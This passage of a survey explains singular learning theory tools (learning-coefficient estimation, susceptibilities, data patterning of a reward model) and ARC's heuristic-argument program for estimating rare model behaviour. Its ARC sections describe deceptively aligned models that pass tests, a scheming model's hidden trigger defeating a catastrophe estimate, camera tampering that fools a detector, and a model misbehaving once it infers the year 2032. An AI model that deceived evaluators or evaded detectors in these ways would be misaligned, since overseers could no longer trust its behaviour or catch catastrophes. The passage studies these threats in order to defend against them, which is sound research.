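For a million data points, n/log n is about 72,400. If the average loss during sampling is 0.001 higher than at the trained weights, the estimated LLC is about 72.

For the toy losses with a million points, perfect sampling would give 1.00 for the bowl, which is correct, and 0.42 for the cross instead of 0.5, because the logarithmic factor still matters at that size. The same factor affects estimates of the free energy. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) explains that an average at this temperature misses the log log n term, which is about 2.6 when m is 2 and n is a million.

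The choice of 1/log n comes from Watanabe, who proved that for any dataset there is exactly one inverse temperature at which the average total loss equals the free energy, and that this value approaches 1/log n as the data grow. One sampling run can then replace runs at many temperatures. A low inverse temperature also makes the estimate less sensitive to random variation in the dataset. For a coefficient of 10 and a million data points, Watanabe's theorem implies that this variation typically shifts the estimate by less than about 6%, if the model can represent the truth exactly.

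### Where the estimator breaks

The step size causes the most trouble. According to Lau and colleagues, if it is too small, the sampler doesn't get far enough from its starting point and the estimate comes out too low. If it is too large, the run becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or the numbers overflow. They also warn that the estimate can be far too low if the loss is still rising slowly. In their largest tests, they ran 50,000 steps and used only the last 10%.

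A run can also drift to an area with lower loss than its starting point, and the estimate can then turn negative, though a true LLC is never negative. Strengthening the pull γ keeps the run closer, but too strong a pull outweighs the gradient, and the samples then provide little information about the shape of the loss. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as a region wide enough to capture the volume of the minimum and narrow enough to exclude its neighbours. There is no formula for finding this region. When runs go wrong, Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10, but they used 100 for a small language model.

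SGLD can also take a lot of compute, because it may need many passes through the data before it settles. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes an alternative that estimates the local volume itself from a small number of samples and also works far from a minimum.

The theory behind the estimator has gaps too. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the pull towards the starting point gives the same coefficient as a hard boundary around it. Watanabe's theorems also need a condition that can fail when a singular model can't represent the true distribution exactly. A language model trained on human text is probably such a model, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

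Even the sampler, SGLD, lacks a convergence guarantee. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that existing convergence proofs assume the gradient doesn't grow too fast as the weights move away. That assumption fails for deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by two or more matrices in a row, because their gradient grows faster than the proofs allow. Hitchcock and Hoogland treat the estimator's success despite this as an open theoretical problem.

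### Checks against exact values

Without a proof, the best evidence comes from models whose coefficient mathematicians have worked out. Watanabe's 2012 test used linear networks with six inputs, six outputs and one hidden layer. He generated 100 datasets of 500 points each from a network with three hidden units and estimated the coefficient for networks with one to six hidden units. He used a slower sampler than SGLD and compared averages at two temperatures.

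| Hidden units | Weights | Half the weights | Exact coefficient | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 | 10 | 9.93 |
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 |
| 4 | 48 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 |
| 6 | 72 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 |

Every average is within 3% of the exact value. The largest network has a coefficient of 17, less than half the 36 it would have in classical statistics. Two of the three largest errors are for networks with four and six hidden units, where the multiplicity is 2.

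Lau and colleagues then tested their estimator on randomly generated deep linear networks with between about 1,000 and 100 million weights. The estimates closely followed the exact values from a formula by the mathematician Miki Aoyagi, although some runs diverged and produced no estimate. The comparison was imperfect because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the perfect settings of a network, while Lau and colleagues sampled around a random perfect setting, whose true coefficient could have been higher.

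Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this weakness by calculating the exact LLC at the same weights where they ran the sampler. They compared five samplers, and SGLD did not do especially well. At the step sizes where its average error was close to zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Its estimates were accurate at typical perfect settings and consistently too low at the ones with the most room. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of that weight's gradient, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, though its estimates were too high at typical settings. The calculation for typical settings is so demanding that they could do it only for networks with up to about 10,000 weights.

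Deep linear networks can only compute linear functions, and no one has exact values for a language model. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore checked whether estimates for a small four-layer language model were at least stable. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers with no warning.

For this reason, researchers mostly compare LLC estimates made with the same settings, for example at different points in one training run, and put less weight on any single value. Errors that affect all the estimates equally then matter little, as long as the estimates are in the right order. On the deep linear networks, the RMSProp version and a similar adaptive sampler ranked pairs of networks correctly more often than the other three samplers, and over a wider range of step sizes.

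## What singular learning theory has shown on neural networks

Researchers have compared LLC estimates to find stages in training and to distinguish the parts of a small language model. More recently they have used a related quantity to choose training data. Most of the experiments come from Timaeus and its collaborators, and the networks studied have grown from 3 million weights to 9 billion.

### Stages in training

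Timaeus began with developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a network during training. The idea borrows from developmental biology, which explains an adult organism partly by how it grew. The main test case was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer's attention heads let it use earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) when it predicts the next one. The test network had 3 million weights and two layers of eight heads each, and it trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a public collection of text (Wang and Murfet, *Patterning*, 2026).

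Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC repeatedly during this run. By Timaeus's account, the network passed through five stages, and changes in the LLC marked boundaries that didn't show in the loss. The stages corresponded to patterns in the text. In one, the network learned bigrams, meaning which token tends to follow which. In a later one, it learned induction, which lets it continue a repeated phrase. If "the cat" has appeared once, the network predicts "cat" the next time it reads "the". This requires heads in both layers, which together form the induction circuit. Other researchers had described induction circuits in 2022 without using singular learning theory, so this experiment mainly showed that the LLC responds to changes people already knew about.

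Liam Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of number pairs. A hidden linear rule generated each sequence, and the network had to infer the rule and predict the next value. Because the training rules came from a fixed set, a network could either memorise the set or learn ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear rule. The networks memorised the rules when the set was small and learned ridge regression when it was large. When the set was of intermediate size, they learned ridge regression first and later replaced it with memorisation.

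The free-energy trade-off accounts for this. Memorisation has the lower loss on the training rules, but its LLC grows with the number of rules. The general method therefore has the lower free energy until there is enough data for memorisation's lower loss to outweigh its extra complexity. But the formula depends on the number of data points, and the switch happened over training time, so the explanation has to assume that a longer run acts like a larger dataset.

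### Telling attention heads apart

The ordinary LLC gives one number for a whole network. Timaeus's refined LLC varies the weights of a single component while the rest stay fixed, and it can also measure the loss on one kind of text, such as code. Timaeus tracked the refined LLC for every attention head in the 3-million-weight model and saw the heads separate into types during training. Some became induction heads, some matched brackets, and some specialised in code or ordinary prose.

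The same work led to the discovery of a previously undescribed circuit that handles multigrams, which are common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent. This circuit is the best early evidence that these tools can find something new, although the network is far too small to be a safety concern itself.

### Susceptibilities

In 2025 Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced a finer tool, the susceptibility. It measures the change that the Bayesian posterior predicts in some part of a network when the training data changes slightly. The term comes from physics, where it describes how a material responds to a disturbance such as a magnetic field.

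Researchers can estimate this without retraining. They sample weights near the trained ones, as they do for the LLC. For each sample, they record a chosen component's excess loss, which is how far the loss rises when only that component varies, and the model's loss on a particular token in its context minus its average loss. The component's susceptibility to that token is the negative of the covariance between these two numbers. Extra weight on a token makes the samples that predict it well more probable, so if those samples also tend to have a high excess loss for the component, the component's average excess loss goes up.

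For example, a head's excess loss might be 0.1 in one sample and 0.3 in another, equally probable one, while the token's loss is 0.2 above average in the first and 0.2 below in the second. The head's average excess loss is then 0.2, its covariance with the token's loss is −0.02 and the susceptibility is 0.02. If a tenth of the data is shifted towards that token, and the sample size times the inverse temperature is 10, the average is predicted to rise by 10 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.02, to 0.22. Recalculating the average directly from the samples' new probabilities gives 0.2197.

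Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the attention heads of the 3-million-weight model. The second-strongest pattern linked repeated phrases in the text to the induction circuit, so the method recovered a known circuit from the heads' responses to data alone.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) moved to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. It computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters of tokens to which the model responds in similar ways. The clusters include opening brackets in multiple-choice answers, exponents of 2, and words such as "thus" and "therefore". Half of them matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break another model's internal activity into separate pieces. Gordon and colleagues take this as validation. The other half could be structure that the autoencoders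 missed or clusters that mean little, and the comparison is loose because the autoencoders came from a larger model, Pythia-70M. The clusters also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

### Choosing training data

A table of susceptibilities shows which data affect which parts of a network. Wang and Murfet run the calculation backwards in a method they call patterning. They choose a change in the network and solve for the smallest change in the data that should produce it.

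They first tried it on the induction circuit. They trained 16 copies of the 3-million-parameter model and gave the tokens most closely tied to the circuit a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With a weight of 4, they formed sooner, and there were often three instead of the usual one or two. The theory predicted this, but anyone who knew that induction heads copy repeated phrases could have guessed that ignoring the repeats would stop them forming.

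The second experiment is a better test because the networks could learn either of two algorithms that fit the training data equally well. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets of each type. Only its answers on the omitted strings show which method it uses.

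Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 networks that ranged from pure counting to correct nesting, and looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other. Strings that were almost nested raised the LLC of the nesting solution more, which should shift the posterior away from that solution. All 100 networks trained with extra strings of this kind learned to count, and their average accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.004, compared with 0.310 with the original data.

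Wang and Murfet used a second set of strings to try to raise the LLC of counting. Average accuracy rose to 0.497, as intended, but the LLC fell for both solutions, and fell further for nesting. They suggest that they changed the data too much for the theory, which covers only very small changes.

### A reward model with 9 billion weights

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team formed a nonprofit called Sequent, now renamed Resolution (Jack Clark, *Import AI 461*, 2026). Its founders include Murfet and Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has granted it $160 million, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Clark describes a portfolio of research bets, so the grant does not reflect a judgment of singular learning theory alone.

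In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) at Resolution applied patterning to a reward model. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, then use its scores to train a chatbot. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers whatever their content. Wang and colleagues wanted to reduce this bias in a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, by reweighting the reward model's 74,508 training pairs.

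Wang and colleagues measured the bias with RM-Bench, a test that presents right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The right answer has the more elaborate style on Easy questions, the wrong answer has it on Hard questions, and the styles match on Normal questions. The team aimed to raise the loss on Easy questions and lower it on Hard ones. The figures are percentages of correct choices, averaged over five runs.

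| Test | Ordinary training | Patterning |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| RewardBench 2 (a separate test) | 77.4 | 76.0 |

The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. The gap vanished on chat questions, but accuracy on Hard coding questions rose only from 29.1% to 29.4%.

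Patterning also lowered accuracy by 44 points on Easy questions that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. Wang and colleagues found that it had sharply reduced the weight of 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Restoring those pairs to normal weight cut the drop to 13 points without reducing the gain on Hard questions. A target with separate goals for each type of question mostly avoided the problem, but it gained only 10.2 points on Hard questions and lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2.

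The closest competing method is SteerRM, which uses sparse autoencoders to find a reward model's formatting features and suppresses them. Its best reported gain on Hard questions is 13.2 points, compared with 14.2 for patterning, but on a different reward model. SteerRM requires no training, whereas patterning took about 2,000 hours on high-end chips to estimate the susceptibilities and then required retraining the model. A simple reweighting by answer length did far worse than patterning, so the susceptibilities contained information beyond length. Patterning's weights also worked on Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, with gains of 16.0 and 13.6 points, but the gain on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was only 2.8.

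Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their tests was truly held out, because RM-Bench both defined the target and measured success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Even so, their result is the most practical one the theory has produced, though it roughly ties with an existing method and comes from the founders' own group. The multigram circuit, found in a network 3,000 times smaller, is still the clearest case of researchers using the theory's tools to find something others had missed.

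### Scaling to billions of parameters

In its first months, Timaeus was unsure whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at a useful scale. In early 2025 it announced that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, which had removed its main concerns about tractability. It credited better use of memory and methods borrowed from adaptive optimisers. It said that a few hundred samples from a handful of runs often gave consistent measurements, even on large models.

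Later work supports that engineering claim, although consistent measurements can all be wrong in the same way. Einar Urdshals and colleagues used these tools on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and connected the LLC with how far a model can be compressed. Compression matters for security because a thief has less to copy if a model compresses well, and Timaeus had planned a project on this with the UK AI Security Institute.

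*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that the standard sampler for estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) moves each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions. If so, the estimate describes a region much larger than the neighbourhood of the trained network, which the LLC is supposed to measure. Pulling the sampler back towards the trained weights strongly enough to preserve the predictions leaves the samples with almost no information about the loss.

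### A test by outsiders

Ji and colleagues, who work at the University of California, Los Angeles, and have no stated tie to Timaeus, tested whether the geometry of a component's weights agrees with what the component does. They first identified which components of Pythia-1B match brackets by switching components off and measuring how much worse the model did. The circuit they found this way, without using singular learning theory, has 26 of the 144 components. They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at 154 points in training, restricting the measurements to weights that hardly changed the model's predictions.

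At the end of training, components with higher LLC estimates tended to cause more damage when switched off, with a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text instead of artificial strings. During training, changes in curvature, which is how steeply the loss rises around the weights, also tracked changes in a component's effect, with a typical correlation of 0.51. Much of this came from a trend that the whole model shared, since pairing each component's curvature with the typical effect across all components gave a correlation of 0.50.

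Two of the findings raise doubts about the LLC. First, in the region where predictions held steady, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the LLC estimate, and everything else typically added about 0.03%. Statisticians could measure curvature long before Watanabe's theory. Second, at the setting where the estimate counts constrained directions, as the LLC is meant to, it barely tracked the growth of the circuit's own components. Those components grew stronger along directions the data had already constrained, which doesn't change the count.

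In a third finding, however, the standard sampler's estimates tracked the model's learning of how far back the last open bracket was, while none of the strictly local measures did. The sampler therefore detects something real, even if local geometry doesn't explain it. Ji and colleagues studied one model and one artificial task, so their results don't establish how the tools behave on other models or tasks.

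Other papers apply these tools to new subjects. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses the LLC to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its data and generalises only much later. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies susceptibilities to networks trained on physical data. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, provided the computing.

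### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that the theory describes a Bayesian posterior, while developers train networks by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet concede that the link between the two is a hypothesis. They cite earlier evidence for it and argue that their own experiments add more, because interventions designed for the posterior affected ordinary training as predicted.

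The bracket experiment supports that reply only in part. If two solutions have the same loss, the two-term formula makes the odds between them n, the number of training examples, raised to the power of the gap in their LLCs. With a gap of 1 and 10,000 examples, the simpler solution would be 10,000 times as probable. But ordinary training on the original data produced both kinds of network, in proportions that depended on the architecture and the random starting weights, so gradient descent evidently doesn't sample from the posterior. The experiments support the weaker claim that changing the LLCs shifts which solutions training tends to find. That may be enough for alignment, but the formula then gives only the direction of an effect, not its size. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about the reward model, where they changed the data too much for the theory to predict the outcome.

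Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, made a broader critique in 2023, arguing that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. In his view, the theory describes how a Bayesian learner behaves as data accumulate, but generalisation depends on which functions a network favours among those that fit the data. He attributed this preference to how the architecture maps weights to functions, and said a singular model could favour functions that generalise poorly.

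Murfet accepts part of this in his published work. A paper he co-wrote with Lau and colleagues uses a lookup table to show that a low LLC need not mean a simple function. Patterning is a more practical answer because it doesn't depend on the simplest solution being the good one. In the bracket experiment, training moved towards whichever solution the data had made relatively simpler, and the experimenter could choose which. This doesn't rebut Skalse's claim about explanation, but the claim matters less to anyone who mainly wants control.

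Critics can also say that the LLC confirms what people already knew. This is fair for the induction circuit, and the test at UCLA suggests that simpler measures can do much of what the LLC does. Defenders can point to the multigram circuit and the stage boundaries that the loss didn't show. A new instrument also has to reproduce known results before anyone should believe its new ones, and the matches with sparse autoencoders serve that purpose. But this defence gets weaker as the years pass without a larger discovery.

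The last objection is that measurement leads only indirectly to safer models. This was hard to answer until 2026, but patterning now gives a direct route from a measured fault to a change in the training data. Someone must still measure the fault. Wang and colleagues say their method applies to any bias that a benchmark can measure, but a deceptively aligned model behaves well on benchmarks. Even in the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet needed examples of both kinds of network and a test that told them apart.

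### Scores on the survival traits

Based on work published by late 2026, the program scores 2 for empirical contact because its predictions have been tested against measurements on Pythia and Gemma, which other people built for other purposes. Timaeus predicted stages in training before it found them, but too loosely to earn a 3. The program also scores 2 for modest scope because the theory addresses a bounded question about complexity, but Murfet's group claims that such answers will add up to control over how models generalise. It scores 2 for closeness to real training because the formalism includes weights, loss and data but not the optimiser. It scores 2 for outside users because the UCLA study computed LLC estimates without the founders' involvement. The patterned reward model doesn't raise this to 3, because the founding group trained it. The program scores 1 for an early signal of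 failure because Timaeus named doubts that could have defeated the idea, such as transitions in training being too rare to matter, but set no measurable threshold or date for them.

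## How heuristic arguments predict a computation without proof or sampling

Singular learning theory estimates complexity by randomly sampling weights. ARC wants to use heuristic arguments to predict a network's behaviour from its weights alone, much as mathematicians can estimate how many primes of some kind exist without counting them or proving a theorem. Such an argument gives a best guess, which later arguments can revise.

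### The presumption of independence

Most of these arguments rest on the presumption of independence, a rule described in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). If you can estimate the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they relate, you multiply them to estimate the probability of both. If you later notice a connection, you revise the estimate. Mathematicians have long used this rule informally.

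The standard example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N, or 5,240 below one million. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers that chance, and together these corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to 6,920. Primes are also more common among smaller numbers, and allowing for that raises the estimate to about 8,250. This is within 1% of the true count, 8,169, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

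The same rule fails completely for neighbours, x and x + 1. It again predicts 5,240 prime pairs below a million, and it gives probability 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two neighbours is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in a heuristic argument account for bad luck but not for the risk that somebody has overlooked a connection.

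### What a formal version would need

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and gives no verdict on the statement unless the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues want a counterpart called a heuristic estimator, which would take a statement and any number of arguments and always return a best guess. It would need to accept several arguments because one may undermine another.

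They list six properties that a good estimator should have, and they knew of no estimator with all six. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and irrelevant arguments shouldn't change its estimates. Simple candidates fail, such as an estimator that always guesses the midpoint of whatever bounds someone has proved. If A and B are complicated yes-or-no quantities about which nobody can prove anything, this estimator gives a probability of 1/2 to each of the four combinations (both, neither, only A, only B), so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

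They also don't expect every valid argument to improve an estimate. For twin primes, when N is very large, the full set of corrections multiplies the simple estimate by about 1.32, but someone who noticed only that x + 2 must be odd would double the estimate and end up further from the truth.

*Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, by a critic looking for the strongest version of ARC's case, concludes that statistical and logical reasoning are separate and don't merge into one formalism. By 2025 ARC had set aside the general formal language to concentrate on neural networks, so the dispute remains open.

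### The no-coincidence principle

A heuristic estimate is useful only if its failures have causes that someone could find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a principle to that effect: anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation, and Gowers thinks they would be right to expect one.

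In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in February 2025, Eric Neyman turned this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. A circuit is a set of simple logic gates that turns a string of bits into another string, and in a reversible circuit different inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture concerns circuits with 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. It claims that there is an algorithm V, which runs in polynomial time and takes a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

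- for every circuit with the coincidence, some advice makes V accept, and the length of that advice is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice exists.

"Polynomial" means that the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

For n = 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and 2²⁰ (1,048,576) of its possible inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number that do is therefore 1,024, and the chance that none do is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit where none do must have some structure that prevents it. For example, a circuit that simply flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

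At this size, a computer could check all million inputs without advice, so the conjecture matters for larger circuits. With n = 100, there are 2²⁰⁰ inputs, and random testing would practically never find a hit even if the circuit had an enormous number of them. An earlier draft of the conjecture used circuits that always output 1, but Neyman dropped that version partly because a verifier could succeed by trying a few random inputs.

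The 99% is essential because the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP if V could never accept a circuit that lacked the coincidence. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP, which says roughly that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Neyman's version allows advice that sometimes makes V wrongly accept a circuit. For example, a 30-bit circuit might leave the first ten bits alone and scramble the other 20. The scrambled part then receives only 1,024 different inputs ending in ten zeros, so the expected number of hits is one, and the chance of none is about 37%. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have no hits, and because they differ from the rest only by luck, V will probably accept the rest too.

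The conjecture is hard to test, and Neyman suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it even if it is true. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, with one further assumption, a slightly weaker version implies much stronger ones, but this doesn't settle whether any of them is true. ARC says it might lose faith that networks are explainable, and change direction, if the conjecture were refuted. Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, points to an awkward case in ordinary mathematics. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns the existence of certain square grids of +1s and −1s, but ARC could find no simple argument for it.

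### Mechanistic estimates

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from the structure of a computation and doesn't assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Sampling makes that assumption. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, illustrated the difference in June 2026 by asking what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, have an even number of prime factors. If a number with an even count scores +1 and a number with an odd count scores −1, the task is to estimate the average score.

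Suppose each number scores +1 if it has an even number of factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Someone checks 1,000 numbers at random and finds 520 with an even number of factors and 480 with an odd number, so the scores add up to 40. Sampling divides 40 by 1,000 to get an average of 0.04, which implies that 52% of all the numbers have an even number of factors. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The 1,000 checked numbers therefore add only their own scores to the estimate. Dividing 40 by all 1.07 billion numbers gives an average of about 0.00000004, so the estimate is still a 50–50 split.

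Here the mechanistic answer is better, but only because its presumptions are good. Mathematicians have proved that the two scores are about equally common, and the independence would follow from the unproved Riemann hypothesis. If 90% of the numbers had an even number of factors, sampling would soon reveal this, while the mechanistic estimator would keep estimating 50% until someone supplied the reason. Winer concedes that such an estimator could perform terribly. He defends it with the no-coincidence principle, which implies that the reason exists and that someone could give it to the estimator as advice.

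ARC accepts this handicap because of deceptive alignment. If a model behaves well on tests in order to deceive, a method that extrapolates from those tests will wrongly predict that it behaves well elsewhere. Winer also applies the rule to every part of the model. If two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator isn't allowed to assume that they are correlated in general. Studying each neuron separately wouldn't be enough, because deception would come from how the neurons interact.

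ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimator with good advice can always match sampling, though Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends the conjecture to every estimation method, if the estimator has access to the network's training history. If that is right, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

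### What the estimates are for

Sampling is weakest when the event is rare, and the events that matter most in AI safety should be very rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If an analysis of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million in total. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate, even if they had never seen it cause a catastrophe.

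The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a single hidden trigger set off all three, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. A scheming model could well contain such a trigger. Training against the estimate makes the problem worse, because it rewards any change that lowers the estimate, including one that exploits a connection the estimator has missed. Winer therefore says the estimator has to be robust to a model that works against it.

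The detector may also be wrong, because a model smarter than it could produce a catastrophic output that looks harmless, such as a tampered camera feed that shows a diamond still in its vault. ARC has proposed mechanistic anomaly detection for this problem. If an estimator contained an explanation of why a model's outputs normally look good, it could flag an output that looked good for some other reason.

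Winer thinks this would fix both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. But he says that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but it is mostly a low priority. So of the two uses, mathematicians can currently work only on estimating the probability of rare catastrophes.

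### Matolcsi's objections

Both uses require someone to find the explanation of a trained network. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network.

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he came to doubt that the agenda was viable. ARC publicised his 2025 critique on its blog. His greatest worry is what he calls empirical regularities. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and no analysis of the weights will find a deeper reason. An explanation must therefore accept some facts as given. But it might then also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as given, which would leave unexamined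 the behaviour ARC wants to examine.

ARC's answer at the time was to give the search for explanations a limited budget and reward it for explaining what matters most. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define the reward. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity causes both. A search that preferred deeper explanations might spend its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never explain the deception.

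He found a related problem in explanations that appeal to goals. For example, people expect to find food in shops because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. An explanation of an AI's success will probably need similar steps, but "the AI wants the camera to show a diamond, and it is competent" describes an honest guard and an AI that tampers with the camera equally well. He put the chance of the ambitious version of the plan working at about 0%, though he expected that the research might still produce a useful technique.

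Jacob Hilton of ARC called the critique a good account of the plan and the common objections to it. In his personal view, the best case for the research was an intermediate goal, a formal framework good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He thought such a framework would probably be useful even if neither planned use worked out. Matolcsi replied that even this goal would run into the problem of empirical regularities. Hilton conceded that Matolcsi was basically right for any realistic use in alignment, since the models that matter learn from real data. He still thought it would be easier to develop a notion of explanation first and then deal with the data.

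When Matolcsi was at ARC, its researchers expected to accept some facts of pure computation without explanation, such as the value of a queen in chess. Christiano now says that ARC should explain everything in a purely computational system and take only facts about the outside data as given. He prefers those facts to be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so an explanation built from simple facts wouldn't include it.

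This change makes the distinction Matolcsi asked for, and it makes failure easier to recognise, because ARC can no longer dismiss a hard case as an empirical regularity. It also demands much more of the explanations. Christiano acknowledges that it moves the difficulty to earlier steps of the plan, and ARC has not yet tested his answer on networks trained on real data.

### Obfuscation and watching training

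The no-coincidence conjecture is only that good advice exists, and cryptography gives a reason to think that finding it could be infeasible. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that no feasible computation can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, an analyst with only those weights might never recover the structure that a good estimate depends on.

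ARC proposes running an explaining algorithm alongside training to observe each change to the weights and record new structure as it forms. The structure may be hidden in the final weights, but gradient descent had to build it step by step. ARC conjectures that the algorithm would need at most a fixed multiple of the computing time that training takes. If it needed the same amount, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

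Winer gives a second reason for watching a model as it learns. The model may learn facts that people don't know, for instance that some chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. An estimator without this fact would find nothing wrong with a plan to use the chemical. If the explainer recorded each fact as the model learned it, the estimator could use those facts to recognise the danger.

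The plan requires ARC's methods to be in place from the first step of training. Matolcsi asks what would happen if a company had stopped training models from scratch and only adjusted a base model it had built years earlier. By his account, ARC accepted that this could be fatal to the plan, and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

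## Tests of heuristic arguments on neural networks

ARC first tested its ideas on rare outputs, because failures too rare to show up in testing can become common when the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that infers the current year from the documents it reads and behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. To catch this, testers would have to forge documents realistic enough for the model to infer that year. With a good estimator, they could fill in uncertain details, such as the president's name, at random and estimate how often the resulting documents would trigger the bad behaviour, even if none of the documents they tried did.

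### Rare outputs in small language models

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Hilton tried several estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers and roughly a million weights. They drew each input token independently and counted it as a "catastrophe" when the model ranked one chosen token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this happened on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They gave each method enough computing power for about 100,000 runs of the model, and used a billion runs to approximate the true probability.

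Plain sampling is nearly useless here. If the event has a probability of 1 in 10 million, 100,000 runs have about a 1% chance of producing it even once.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then weights each input to correct for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original gets a weight of 1/1,000. Wu and Hilton tried two versions, both using gradients to find tokens that push the model towards the target.

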